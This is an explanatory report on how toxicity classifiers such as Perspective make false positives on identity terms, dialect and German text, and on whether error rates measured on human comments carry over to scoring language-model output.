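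Other comparisons depend more on the assumptions used. For late 2022, Wu and Resnick's estimates put Twitter below Reddit in toxicity under one of their assumptions and above it under the other. Wu and Resnick also warn that measuring the share of comments above a threshold counts a comment just over it the same as one that scores 0.99, even though the second is much more likely to be toxic. Two collections can therefore have the same share above 0.7 and differ in how toxic they are.

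To check the threshold again, two members of the research team each coded the same 690 replies as civil or uncivil. Of the replies scoring above 0.7, both coders called more than three quarters uncivil, and at least one coder called nearly all of them uncivil. The precision of the threshold therefore depends partly on how many coders must call a reply uncivil for it to count as uncivil. Kumar and colleagues fitted a separate threshold to each of their raters, which raised accuracy by 86%.

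A small change in what counts as a correct flag can affect precision even more. In the first study, Hua and colleagues examined 100 flagged replies to Omar Navarro, a Republican running against the Democrat Maxine Waters. They found that 91 were adversarial but only 18 were aimed at Navarro, because many people used the replies to attack Waters. The same threshold therefore had a precision of 91% for hostile tweets and 18% for hostility towards the candidate. Across all candidates, 75% of flagged replies targeted the candidate they were addressed to, and 56% of flagged mentions targeted the candidate they named.

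A good result on one set of tweets about American politics can also fail to carry over to another. With a threshold of 0.7, Hua and colleagues got an F1 of 0.73 on their first sample, but Gervais, Dye and Chin found no threshold that gave an F1 above 0.33 for incivility in tweets by members of Congress. Some of that gap may be due to the high share of adversarial tweets in the first sample, which was 44%.

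Hua and colleagues validated a threshold of 0.7 for finding adversarial tweets to House candidates in 2018, with the version of Perspective then running. After the change of May 2022, the same threshold would have flagged fewer of the same tweets. Anyone who wants to use 0.7 on other texts, or to answer another question, has to label a new sample. The sample does not need to be large. To validate Perspective's scores for a study of TikTok videos, two annotators labelled 100 of the videos as toxic or non-toxic (Biswas, Javadian Sabet and Lin, 2025, *Appendix H*).

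## False positives on identity terms and dialect in comment moderation

A classifier can have a low false-positive rate overall but a very high one for some kinds of comments. The imaginary classifier used earlier to explain error rates flagged 46 of 920 harmless comments, or 5%. Suppose the writer mentioned being gay in 20 of those 920 comments, and the classifier flagged 12 of the 20. Its false-positive rate would be 60% for those comments and still 5% overall. Labelling 100 random comments to check the threshold would probably not reveal the problem, because only about two would mention that the writer was gay.

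Early versions of Perspective gave high toxicity scores to harmless comments containing identity terms, which are words that name a social group, such as "gay" or "Muslim". According to Google, Jigsaw's team had found that the model did well on test data and had audited the raters' labels for mistakes before users discovered the problem.

### How a classifier learns to treat "gay" as toxic

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced the fault to the training data. They worked at Jigsaw and studied a classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. In their test set, which came from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training data had the same prevalence, the toxic share of comments containing "gay"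 was roughly

9.6% × 3% ÷ 0.5% = 58%

So a classifier that called every comment containing "gay" toxic would have been right more often than not. By the same calculation, it would have been right about 38% of the time for "homosexual", 19% for "Muslim" and 11% for "black".

Google describes a second audit of Perspective's training data, which found that most comments with identity terms for race, religion and gender were correctly labeled toxic. The data contained too few harmless comments with the same words. Dixon and colleagues note that their type of model can learn from context, so in principle it could have distinguished "I am a gay man" from an insult. But with few harmless examples, ignoring the context added almost nothing to the model's training error. The imbalance was worst among short comments, which also offer the least context.

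### Testing with templates and adding harmless text

Ordinary test comments are a poor way to find this bias because they have the same imbalance as the training data. Dixon and colleagues therefore wrote sentence templates, such as "I am a [identity] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [identity]", and filled them with about 50 identity terms. They got 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Every term appears in the same sentences, so a difference in error rates between two terms must come from the terms themselves. The sentences are artificial, however, so the error rates do not measure how often the classifier would make mistakes on a real forum.

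To correct this, they added harmless text containing the worst-affected terms to the training data. They added enough for each term to bring the toxic share of text containing it in line with that of the whole collection, treating short and long comments separately. The added text was 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed were harmless. They had 1,000 passages labelled as a check, and 99.5% were harmless. They also trained a version with 4,620 random passages from Wikipedia articles to see whether any extra text would help. They trained each version ten times because results vary from run to run.

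The bias measure adds up the absolute differences between each term's false-positive rate and the overall rate. A second measure does the same for false negatives, which are toxic sentences that the classifier misses. The table also gives the AUC on ordinary comments, which is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

| | Original data | Random text added | Harmless identity text added |
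|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of false-positive differences | 74.1 | 77.7 | 52.9 |
| Sum of false-negative differences | 36.7 | 36.9 | 30.7 |
| AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |

The harmless identity text reduced the false-positive differences by 29%, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary comments. Random text did not help. The sums of these differences apparently cover all ten runs, because a single model's differences across about 50 terms, each at most 1, could not add up to 74. If so, the average gap between a term's false-positive rate and the overall rate fell from about 15 percentage points to about 11.

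Most of the disparity therefore remained. The method also helps only with terms that someone has listed, and Dixon and colleagues expected words with many uses, such as "black" and "white", to be harder.

### Measuring bias without a threshold

The error rates in this test depend on a threshold, which the researchers set where false-positive and false-negative rates were equal on ordinary comments. Because users of Perspective choose different thresholds, Borkan and colleagues, also at Jigsaw, proposed five measures that describe the scores themselves, without a threshold. The measures compare comments that mention a group (the subgroup) with the rest of the collection (the background).

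Three of the measures are AUCs that differ in where the toxic and harmless comments come from. In the abbreviations, "positive" means toxic. BPSN, for example, stands for "background positive, subgroup negative".

| Measure | Toxic comments from | Harmless comments from | A low value warns of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Subgroup | Subgroup | Trouble telling toxic from harmless within the subgroup |
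| BPSN AUC | Background | Subgroup | False positives in the subgroup |
| BNSP AUC | Subgroup | Background | Missed toxicity in the subgroup |

The other two measures are average equality gaps, one for harmless comments and one for toxic comments. Each compares subgroup comments with background comments that have the same label:

average equality gap = probability that the subgroup comment scores higher − ½

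A gap of 0 is ideal. At 0.5, every subgroup comment scores higher than every background comment with the same label, and at −0.5, every subgroup comment scores lower.

Six invented comments are enough to work through the measures. The subgroup here consists of comments that mention gay people.

| Comment | Group | Raters' judgement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Thanks for fixing that link" | Background | Harmless | 0.05 |
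| "The second source looks better" | Background | Harmless | 0.10 |
| "You are a pathetic liar" | Background | Toxic | 0.90 |
| "My brother is gay" | Subgroup | Harmless | 0.55 |
| "I am a gay man" | Subgroup | Harmless | 0.60 |
| "Gay people make me sick" | Subgroup | Toxic | 0.95 |

For the BPSN AUC, we pair the toxic background comment, at 0.90, with each harmless subgroup comment, at 0.55 and 0.60. The toxic comment scores higher in both pairs, so the BPSN AUC is 2 ÷ 2, or a perfect 1. If "You are a pathetic liar" had scored only 0.58, it would have scored higher in only one pair, and the AUC would be 0.5. With the scores in the table, the subgroup AUC and the BNSP AUC are also 1.

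Yet at a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags both harmless comments that mention gay people and neither of the other harmless comments, so the false-positive rates are 100% and 0%. At 0.7 the difference disappears. Perfect AUCs mean that a fair threshold exists, but a user may well have chosen a different one.

The average equality gap for harmless comments does reveal the problem in this example. The subgroup comment scores higher in all four pairs of harmless comments, so the gap is 4 ÷ 4 − ½, or 0.5. If "My brother is gay" had scored 0.01 instead, it would score below both background comments while "I am a gay man" still scored above both, and the gap would be 2 ÷ 4 − ½, or 0. All three AUCs would still be 1, but a threshold of 0.5 would flag half of the harmless subgroup comments and none of the harmless background comments.

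Borkan and colleagues simulate a case much like this, in which a subgroup's scores have the same average as the background's but are more spread out, and none of their five measures detects the difference. The measures are useful for comparing two versions of a classifier, but anyone counting texts that score above 0.5 still needs each group's false-positive rate at that threshold.

### What Jigsaw's retraining changed

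Borkan and colleagues used the measures to compare Perspective's first toxicity model with its sixth, which Jigsaw had retrained with added harmless text. The table shows results on the template sentences for six terms. A higher BPSN AUC and an equality gap closer to 0 are better.

| Term | BPSN AUC, first model | BPSN AUC, sixth model | Gap for harmless sentences, first model | Gap for harmless sentences, sixth model |
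|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| queer | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| black | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.32 |

In the first model, a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" got a higher toxicity score than a toxic sentence about another group 57% of the time. By the sixth model, this happened 9% of the time for "homosexual" but still 16% of the time for "gay".

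The equality gaps changed much less, and for "queer" and "black" they grew. Retraining lowered the scores of harmless sentences with "gay" below those of most toxic sentences, but the remaining gap of 0.47 means that they still scored higher than harmless sentences about other people 97% of the time, almost as often as before.

The bias was larger on real comments than on the templates, and the improvement was less consistent. The sixth model did better for most groups on comments under 100 characters, which the retraining had focused on, but results changed little across comments of all lengths. Results for comments about Black and Asian people did not improve even on short comments, and Jigsaw had added no harmless text for those groups.

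The real comments also show that a high flag rate does not by itself prove bias. Raters judged 28% of the comments that mentioned homosexuality to be toxic, compared with 8% of all comments, so even a perfect classifier would flag comments mentioning homosexuality 3.5 times as often as comments overall.

### Dialect and the people who label it

For dialect, the labels may also be wrong. Many African Americans, though not all, speak African American English, as do some other people. Some of its everyday expressions contain words that other speakers use as insults. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, entered a few examples into Perspective. "I saw him yesterday" scored 0.06, while "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same in the dialect and is not rude, scored 0.95.

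Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, looked for the same effect on a larger scale. They trained a simple classifier on each of five collections of tweets that people had labelled for abuse, then ran the classifiers on samples from two sets of unlabelled tweets. One held 1.1 million tweets by users whose language resembled that of mostly black neighbourhoods, and the other held 14.5 million by users whose language resembled that of mostly white ones. An earlier model had learned these differences in language by matching tweet locations with census data.

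The five classifiers used 11 negative labels between them, such as "hate" and "harassment". They applied nine of these labels significantly more often to the black-aligned tweets than to the white-aligned ones. The widest relative gap was for "offensive", which one classifier applied to 17% of black-aligned tweets and 6.5% of white-aligned ones. Part of the difference could reflect the tweets' content, since some swearwords were several times as common in the black-aligned tweets. When Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets containing the same swearword or slur, the gap usually shrank but did not disappear. Nobody had rated these tweets, so it is unknown how many of the flags were false.

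Sap and colleagues measured false positives. They trained classifiers on two of the same collections and tested them on held-out tweets from each. One classifier flagged 46% of the African American English tweets that raters had not considered offensive, compared with 9% of the white-aligned ones. The other classifier's false positive rates for "abusive" were 26% and 4.5%. The true rates for African American English would be higher if raters had wrongly marked harmless tweets in the dialect as offensive, because flags on those tweets count here as correct.

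But those collections were not typical of Twitter, because their compilers had searched for tweets containing terms from a hate-speech lexicon. When Sap and colleagues scored tweets with Perspective in December 2018, the correlation between dialect and toxicity was 0.31 in one collection and 0.45 in the other. In 100,000 random tweets it was only 0.06, so dialect accounted for less than 1% of the variation in scores. Most tweets don't contain the few expressions that can still raise an individual tweet's score a great deal, such as the one in the example about seeing someone yesterday.

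To find out how much the raters were responsible, Sap and colleagues had three separate groups of crowd workers rate 1,351 tweets again. One group saw only the tweet, another was told its likely dialect, and the third was told the likely race of its author. The table shows the share of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English.

| What the raters knew | Could offend someone | Offends me |
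|---|---|---|
| The tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Its likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Its author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

The extra information reduced the number of "yes" answers to the broader question by between 22% and 29%. Some of that drop may have come from informed raters complying with their instructions, which told them that certain words are usually less toxic when a member of a minority uses them. Sap and colleagues also mention that raters may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

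The experiment is good evidence that raters who do not know who is speaking inflate the labels. It does not show how much of a classifier's bias comes from these raters, because the researchers did not train a classifier on the new ratings. It does suggest that Jigsaw's remedy for identity terms would not be enough for dialect, because adding more tweets labelled by uninformed raters would add more of the same mistakes. Fixing the labels would require collecting ratings differently, for example from people who speak the dialect.

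### The same tweets in German and English

Perspective also gives German text higher toxicity scores than text in other languages, and the cause is unknown. In a random sample of 2.7 million tweets from 11 European countries, Nogara and colleagues found a median score of 0.075 in the German-speaking countries and 0.023 in the others. To check whether people in the German-speaking countries were simply ruder, they also machine-translated German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English. The median score fell from 0.132 to 0.012.

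Italian tweets scored about the same after translation into English, which suggests that the lower English scores were not caused by translation software softening insults. The researchers also translated Italian tweets into German and English, and the German versions again scored higher.

They then counted how many tweets a moderator would remove from a sample of 10,000 at each threshold. At a threshold of 0.7, ten times more tweets exceeded it in German than in English. Across all thresholds, the median increase was about 430%. No human rated the tweets for toxicity, so the comparison does not give a false-positive rate for either language.

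More than a tenth of the German scores also fell on a handful of exact values, identical to eight decimal places. Nogara and colleagues looked for words that might produce these values and found none, and accented letters did not explain them either. Even non-hostile text, such as summaries of Wikipedia articles, scored higher in German. These findings suggest a fault in the model, unlike the bias on identity terms, which can be traced to particular words in the training data. The researchers collected the scores in 2022 and 2023, years after Jigsaw had begun to correct for identity terms.

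### Audits of classifiers in use

Researchers outside Jigsaw have also tested Perspective on speech that its designers may not have had in mind, such as the tweets by drag queens that Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) studied in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens*. They draw on linguistic research into "mock impoliteness", the playful insults that LGBTQ people trade to cope with hostility from others, and warn that a classifier that ignores this purpose may silence the people it should protect.

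In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built a more systematic test from 3,728 short sentences. They chose what to test partly by interviewing staff at 16 organisations that deal with online hate. Each harmless sentence is a slightly altered version of a hateful one, and annotators almost always agreed on the labels. The table shows how often Perspective flagged several kinds of harmless sentence as hateful.

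| Kind of harmless sentence | Example | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Swearing at nobody in particular | A complaint about being stuck somewhere | 2% |
| Neutral mention of a group | "I live with two [identity]" | 16% |
| Praise for a group | "[identity] are great" | 46% |
| Reclaimed slur | A boast in which the speaker uses the slur for themselves | 72% |
| Objection that refers to hate | "You have to stop calling [identity] disgusting" | 82% |
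| Objection that quotes hate | A remark that a quoted insult is hurtful | 84% |
| Rejection of a hateful idea | "No [identity] deserves to die" | 96% |

Two research classifiers did worse on neutral mentions of identity terms, flagging 79% and 41% of them. SiftNinja, a commercial competitor, flagged none, but it missed 92% of the most explicit hate, such as "I hate [identity]", compared with about 1% for Perspective.

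By 2020, Perspective usually did not score a sentence as toxic just because it named a group. Most of its mistakes were on sentences that contained hostile words about a group but rejected them. The text Jigsaw added would not have helped much with these, because encyclopedia articles mention groups neutrally but rarely contain rebuttals of hostile statements about them.

The sentences were written to be difficult, so these percentages do not estimate how often Perspective errs on a real forum. They may not describe its toxicity score either. Perspective let through 85% of insults such as "You make me sick", which HateCheck counts as harmless because they attack no group. A general toxicity score should have flagged them, so the percentages probably come from a narrower attribute such as identity attack.

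Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues tested Perspective and four other commercial services in 2024 (*Lost in Moderation*, 2025). The table gives their results on three collections of human-written text, each split evenly between hateful and harmless texts. Civil Comments comes from Jigsaw, HateXplain consists of short and mostly explicit posts, and the Social Bias Inference Corpus concentrates on stereotypes and implied hate. Each cell gives the false-positive rate, then the share of hateful texts that the service missed.

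| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | Social Bias Inference Corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 3% / 21% | 42% / 21% | 22% / 55% |
| OpenAI | 17% / 26% | 41% / 9% | 9% / 53% |
| Amazon | 8% / 8% | 44% / 20% | 13% / 25% |
| Microsoft | 20% / 28% | 61% / 10% | 32% / 42% |
| Google | 58% / 2% | 77% / 4% | 50% / 22% |

Perspective's false-positive rate was 3% on one dataset and 42% on another. The low figure is for data that Jigsaw published and labelled under its own definition, and Perspective may have seen some of it in training. The high figure is partly due to a different definition, since that test counts a flag as false if the post is rude but not hateful.

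HateXplain also has the imbalance that caused these false positives. In the dataset, 85% of sentences containing neutral identity terms were labeled as hate, so a classifier trained on it would likely learn to associate the terms themselves with hate.

Hartmann and colleagues swapped identity terms for the names of majority groups and compared the scores, to separate the effect of a word from that of the rest of the sentence. Terms for LGBTQ people raised the score in every service and every sample. The effect of "gay" was particularly large, at 0.24 on average, which is enough to lift a harmless sentence from 0.3 to above a threshold of 0.5. Terms for Latino people mostly lowered the score slightly. The researchers suspect that the training data contained too little abuse of this group, which would also make the classifiers more likely to miss such abuse.

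The researchers also read a sample of the false positives from HateXplain and from ToxiGen's machine-written statements. Neutral statements containing an identity term made up 6% of Perspective's false positives, compared with 15% to 27% for the other services. Slurs in harmless texts accounted for 23%, descriptive statements for 16% and objections to hate for 9%. In another 13%, the researchers thought the text was hateful, contrary to the dataset's label.

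## Whether error rates measured on comments apply to generated text

Most of the error rates that researchers have published for toxicity classifiers come from comments. An evaluator who uses them to interpret the flagged share of a language model's output has to assume four things:

1. The classifier's true-positive and false-positive rates on comments are known.
2. Within each kind of text, such as insults or neutral mentions of a group, those rates are the same for generated text.
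3. Generated text contains these kinds in the same proportions.
4. The same share of generated text is toxic, or the evaluator corrects for the difference.

Two kinds of change between collections can violate these assumptions. In a covariate shift, the texts change, but people would still judge any given text the same way. This could happen in a news site's comments if the site started covering religion. In a prior shift, the share of toxic texts changes, but toxic texts and harmless texts each look the same as before. This would happen if the site banned half of its abusive commenters at random. A prior shift changes precision but not the true-positive or false-positive rates, while a covariate shift can change all three.

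Even on comments, error rates vary widely between datasets. In tests by Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective's false-positive rate was 3% on Civil Comments but 42% on HateXplain. An evaluator would have to pick the dataset that most resembles the model's output, and neither looks much like a chatbot's answers.

### Errors within one kind of text

The best reason to expect error rates measured on comments to apply to generated text is that a classifier receives only the words. It gives "I am a gay man" the same score whether a person or a language model wrote it, so a word that raises the scores of comments should also raise the scores of similar generated sentences.

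Perspective is sensitive to identity terms in generated text as well as in comments. In *HateBench*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) had six language models write about 34 social groups and labelled the results for hate speech. Removing refusals left 7,838 texts. In 1,000 of these, they replaced each word in turn with a placeholder to see how much Perspective's score changed. "Gay" had more influence than any other word, though some of the texts were hateful, so this influence was not always a mistake.

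The number of mistakes a classifier will make on generated text is hard to predict from its error rates on comments. A false-positive rate is an average over all harmless texts of a given kind, such as those that mention gay people, and texts of that kind can differ greatly between two collections. The comments might mostly be arguments about marriage, while a chatbot's responses might mostly be advice on coming out. The rates would be nearly the same for comments and generated text if the kinds were narrow enough, but nobody has labelled enough comments to measure a rate for each one.

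Some generated text also has no real equivalent among comments. Welbl and colleagues point out that benchmarks used to cut a model off after 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), which could turn "assistant" into "ass" and trigger a false flag. Longer passages avoid this problem, and Perspective's scores for them tended to agree more closely with human ratings. But Perspective scores only about the first 80 words of a text, and the texts averaged 88 words in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026), which repeated the HateBench study with some newer models.

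An error that is common on comments can disappear on chatbot conversations, so error rates measured on comments can be poor predictors of errors on those conversations. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, had Claude Haiku 5.5, an Anthropic language model, label 1.25 million news comments that people had already rated. Among comments that the raters considered harmless, Haiku flagged those containing "you" or a related word 16.9 percentage points more often than the rest. In conversations between people and chatbots, the difference was −0.2 points. These results are weak evidence about Perspective's error rates, because Haiku is not a comment-trained classifier and the conversations include what the people wrote.

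Subject matter can also affect how much harm classifiers detect. *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation* (2026) adapted the inputs of toxicity benchmarks to fields such as finance. Classifiers then generally detected less harm, most consistently on Gehman and colleagues' RealToxicityPrompts. The paper suggests that specialist vocabulary causes the classifiers to miss harm, though the rewriting may also have made some of the material less harmful.

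Shen and colleagues came closest to testing generated and human-written text of the same kinds. For each group, they compared Perspective's F1 on generated text with its F1 on posts from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. Each figure is the average of the F1 for hateful texts and the F1 for harmless ones.

| Group mentioned | Human-written posts | Generated text |
|---|---|---|
| Bisexual people | 0.85 | 0.75 |
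| Gay people | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Lesbians | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Straight people | 0.76 | 0.83 |

Perspective's F1 for straight people was the lowest of any group in the human-written posts and the highest in the generated text. This reversal does not prove that the error rates changed, because F1 depends on prevalence and different people labelled the two collections. It is still risky to infer from the posts which groups Perspective will do worst on in generated text. Over all groups, its F1 was higher on the generated text (0.82) than on the posts (0.68), so performance is not always worse on generated text.

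### A different mix of texts

The overall false-positive rate can rise even if the rate within each kind of text stays exactly the same. Suppose, with invented figures, that a classifier flags 1% of ordinary harmless texts and 8% of harmless texts that name an identity. If 5% of harmless comments name one, the overall false-positive rate is

95% × 1% + 5% × 8% = 1.35%

Benchmarks that prompt a model about social groups produce many more such texts. If 40% of the harmless outputs name an identity, the rate becomes

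60% × 1% + 40% × 8% = 3.8%

The classifier's false positive rate for each kind of text is the same as before, but its overall false positive rate on harmless text has nearly tripled. If every output named a group, the rate would be 8%.

Besides identity terms, the mix can also change in how often the text uses "you". Yue and Vance found that Detoxify flagged 2.6% of harmless news comments without a "you" and 8.4% of those that used the word four or more times. Among harmless comments that opened a thread, 23% addressed someone as "you". In the chatbot conversations, between 56% and 75% of harmless turns addressed someone that way, depending on how far the conversation had gone. If Detoxify's rates carried over, the more frequent use of "you" would by itself lead to more false positives in the conversations.

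In HateBench, for example, GPT-4 used more profanity for emphasis than GPT-3.5 did. Profanity appeared in 53% of GPT-4's harmless texts, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's. Perspective flagged 53.7% of GPT-4's harmless texts and 18.5% of GPT-3.5's.

The change in mix could account for the whole increase only if Perspective flagged nearly every harmless text with profanity and about 2% of those without, at the same rates for both models. It is more likely that the rates within each kind of text also differed between the models. Shen and colleagues also found that GPT-4's texts were harder to read and used a wider vocabulary, and that they resembled human posts less than the other models' texts did.

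An evaluator's choice of prompts affects the mix of texts being scored as much as the choice of model does. Many of the HateBench texts came from jailbreak prompts, and Becker and colleagues noticed that these prompts led to swearing even in answers that were not hateful. A false-positive rate measured on those answers would not apply to the same model's answers to ordinary questions.

### When toxic text is rare

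The prevalence of hateful text varies even more than the mix. In the HateBench collection, 14% of the texts from direct requests were hateful, compared with 61% of those from jailbreaks. Prevalence also changes as companies update their models. In the original study, raters judged 31% of GPT-4's texts hateful. In the repeat, none of GPT-4's 699 usable texts were judged hateful, nor were any from two newer OpenAI models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS.

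A language model assigned most of the labels in the repeat. It agreed with a human on 88% of 900 texts, and on all 200 from the two newer models, so those two probably did produce no hateful text. If a collection contains no hateful text, every flag is a false positive, even when the false-positive rate is low.

Precision falls as toxic text becomes rarer, as in the earlier example of an imaginary classifier. The next table, also hypothetical, adds the effect of a different mix of texts. In every case, the classifier catches 80% of toxic texts and has one of the two false-positive rates calculated above.

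| Prevalence | False-positive rate | Share flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.35% | 9.2% | 87% |
| 10% | 3.8% | 11.4% | 70% |
| 0.5% | 1.35% | 1.7% | 23% |
| 0.5% | 3.8% | 4.2% | 10% |

After Welbl and colleagues made a model less toxic, human raters disagreed more often with Perspective's high scores, a sign that the classifier's precision had dropped.

When toxic outputs are rare, the flagged share also understates progress in reducing them. If a developer reduces a model's toxic outputs from 0.5% to 0.1%, the flagged share at the lower false-positive rate falls only from 1.74% to 1.43%, so an 80% reduction in toxicity looks like an 18% reduction. A model that never wrote anything toxic would still have a flagged share of 1.35%.

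### Correcting the flagged share

An evaluator who knows both error rates can work back from the flagged share to the prevalence. The derivation in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) starts from the fact that flags come from two sources, toxic texts that the classifier catches and harmless ones that it flags by mistake:

flag rate = true-positive rate × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

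Solving for prevalence gives

prevalence = (flag rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language models that grade other models' answers. It adjusts the estimated rate for a whole collection, much as the odds correction adjusts a single score.

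The correction works under a pure prior shift, where the share of correct answers differs between collections but the judge's error rates do not. Lee and colleagues simulated this by taking error rates from collections in which 25% to 75% of the answers were correct and applying them to one in which half were. The corrected estimate stayed accurate throughout, while three other methods became biased as the shares moved apart. Lee and colleagues consider equal error rates realistic when an evaluator uses the same judge and prompt for both collections, although they acknowledge that a text's length and style may also influence the verdict.

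For a toxicity classifier, a change in the mix of texts is enough to break that condition. Return to the invented model with a true prevalence of 0.5% and a false-positive rate of 3.8%. The classifier flags 4.18% of its outputs. An evaluator who has only the rate from comments, 1.35%, will calculate

(4.18% − 1.35%) ÷ (80% − 1.35%) = 3.6%

This is seven times the true figure because the correction removes only as many false positives as the classifier would have made on comments. The additional false positives on generated text are still counted as toxic.

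If the false-positive rate measured on comments is too high for the text being scored, subtracting it from the share of text flagged can give a negative estimate of toxicity. Welbl and colleagues report that Perspective gave a score of at least 0.5 to only 0.6% of C4, a large filtered collection of web text. Subtracting the 3% false-positive rate from Civil Comments would give an estimate of −2.4%. That is obviously wrong, but an error would be harder to notice in a plausible estimate such as 3.6%.

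The correction needs a lot of labels even when the error rates carry over. Suppose an evaluator labels 1,000 outputs to measure the false-positive rate and gets 1.35%. By Lee and colleagues' formula, the margin of error on the corrected prevalence is then about 0.9 percentage points, which is too wide to detect a prevalence of 0.5%. If the evaluator instead ignored the classifier and counted the toxic texts among the same 1,000 outputs, the margin would be about 0.4 points. Lee and colleagues found the same problem on a benchmark of chatbot answers, where none of the seven language-model judges they tested was accurate enough for the corrected figure to improve on human labels alone.

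### Whether the errors cancel in a comparison

Many evaluators only want to know which of two models is more toxic. They might reply that a classifier's mistakes inflate both figures equally, so the comparison is still fair. If both models' outputs draw the same error rates, this is largely right, because the equation for the flag rate then gives

difference in flag rates = (true-positive rate − false-positive rate) × difference in prevalence

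Classifier errors shrink the measured difference between two models' toxicity rates but cannot reverse it, as long as the classifier flags toxic texts more often than harmless ones. Suppose 1% of Model A's outputs are toxic and 0.5% of Model B's. With a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1.35% for both models, the classifier flags 2.14% of Model A's outputs and 1.74% of Model B's. The gap shrinks from 0.5 to 0.4 percentage points, but Model A still has the higher rate.

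Suppose Model B writes about social groups more often, so the classifier's false-positive rate on its outputs is 3.8%. The classifier then flags 4.18% of them, and Model B appears about twice as toxic as Model A when it is really half as toxic. Adjusting both figures with the false-positive rate measured on comments gives a correct 1% for Model A but 3.6% for Model B, which widens Model B's apparent excess from 2.0 to 2.6 percentage points.

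Two models can produce different mixes of output from the same prompts. When Becker and colleagues sent the same 1,836 requests to GPT-5-nano and Mistral-Instruct, an open model from the French company Mistral, GPT-5-nano produced 1,521 refusals or other unusable answers and Mistral-Instruct produced six. A classifier would mostly be scoring polite refusals from GPT-5-nano and text about social groups from Mistral-Instruct.

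HateBench's measured rates show that classifier errors can hide most of a real difference between models. Excluding refusals, raters judged 72% of GPT-3.5's texts hateful and 31% of GPT-4's, a gap of 41 points. Perspective caught 87% of hateful texts across all six models. If it caught that share from each of these two, it flagged about 68% of GPT-3.5's texts and 64% of GPT-4's, a gap of only 4 points. If it had wrongly flagged GPT-4's harmless texts at the same rate as GPT-3.5's, the gap would still have been about 28 points.

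In Yue and Vance's study of comments, toxicity as judged by human raters fell by 0.12 percentage points with each level of replies in a thread. Haiku's labels instead showed a rise of 0.93 points per level, mainly because deeper replies more often contain the word "you". The standard correction for error rates more than doubled this false rise, to 2.02 points. Detoxify, which Yue and Vance used as a stand-in for Perspective, produced no such rise.

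Human ratings of comments from 14 news sites put 74 pairs of sites in a clear order by their share of toxic comments. Haiku reversed 16 of those pairs. Three classifiers trained on comments from the same collection reversed at most one pair. A fourth classifier, the Dynabench model, reversed 19, although it targets hate speech rather than toxicity in general. So errors can cancel quite well when a classifier scores the kind of text it was trained on, but chatbot output is a different kind of text from the comments used to train a comment classifier.

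It is safer to label some output from each model in the comparison. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this with language models as judges of exam answers. In biology, one model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than another, but one judge's uncorrected grades showed it 12.7 points behind. Correcting those grades with the same error rates for both models widened the apparent gap to 33 points. The judge was much worse at grading one model's answers than the other's, so the shared rates were badly wrong for at least one of them.

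Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the margin of error then ranged from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. A better method started from the human labels on each model's own answers and used the judge's grades only to refine them. It correctly identified the better model but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points instead of 4.8. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate separately for each model, since a large difference between the two models is a warning that their errors will not cancel.

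## False positives on generated text, checked against human ratings

Few studies have compared a toxicity classifier's scores with human ratings of a language model's output. Welbl and colleagues did so in unusual detail in 2021. They used several methods to make a language model less toxic and had people rate its output before and after. The model had 1.4 billion parameters, which is tiny by today's standards, and was trained on C4, a collection of web text. It continued a given passage instead of answering questions as a chatbot does.

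### Detoxifying a model and rating its output

The researchers tried three methods of detoxification, and all of them relied on a toxicity classifier:

- **Training-data filtering** removed web documents with high Perspective scores before training. The strictest version dropped everything above 0.05.
- **Output filtering** generated up to four continuations of a prompt and returned the first that scored below 0.01 on a separate classifier, or the lowest-scoring one if none did. The researchers made this classifier by training BERT, a general-purpose language model, on Civil Comments.
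- **Steering** adjusted the model's internal calculations as it wrote, so that text became less likely if a small toxicity classifier would flag it.

The table shows results for continuations of up to 100 tokens. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations scored above 0.5 on Perspective. The last column gives the rank correlation between Perspective's scores and human ratings, which is 1 if both put the texts in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

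| Version of the model | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, other prompts | Correlation with raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detoxification | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Steering | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| Output filtering | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| Strict training-data filtering | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| Strict training-data filtering and output filtering | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
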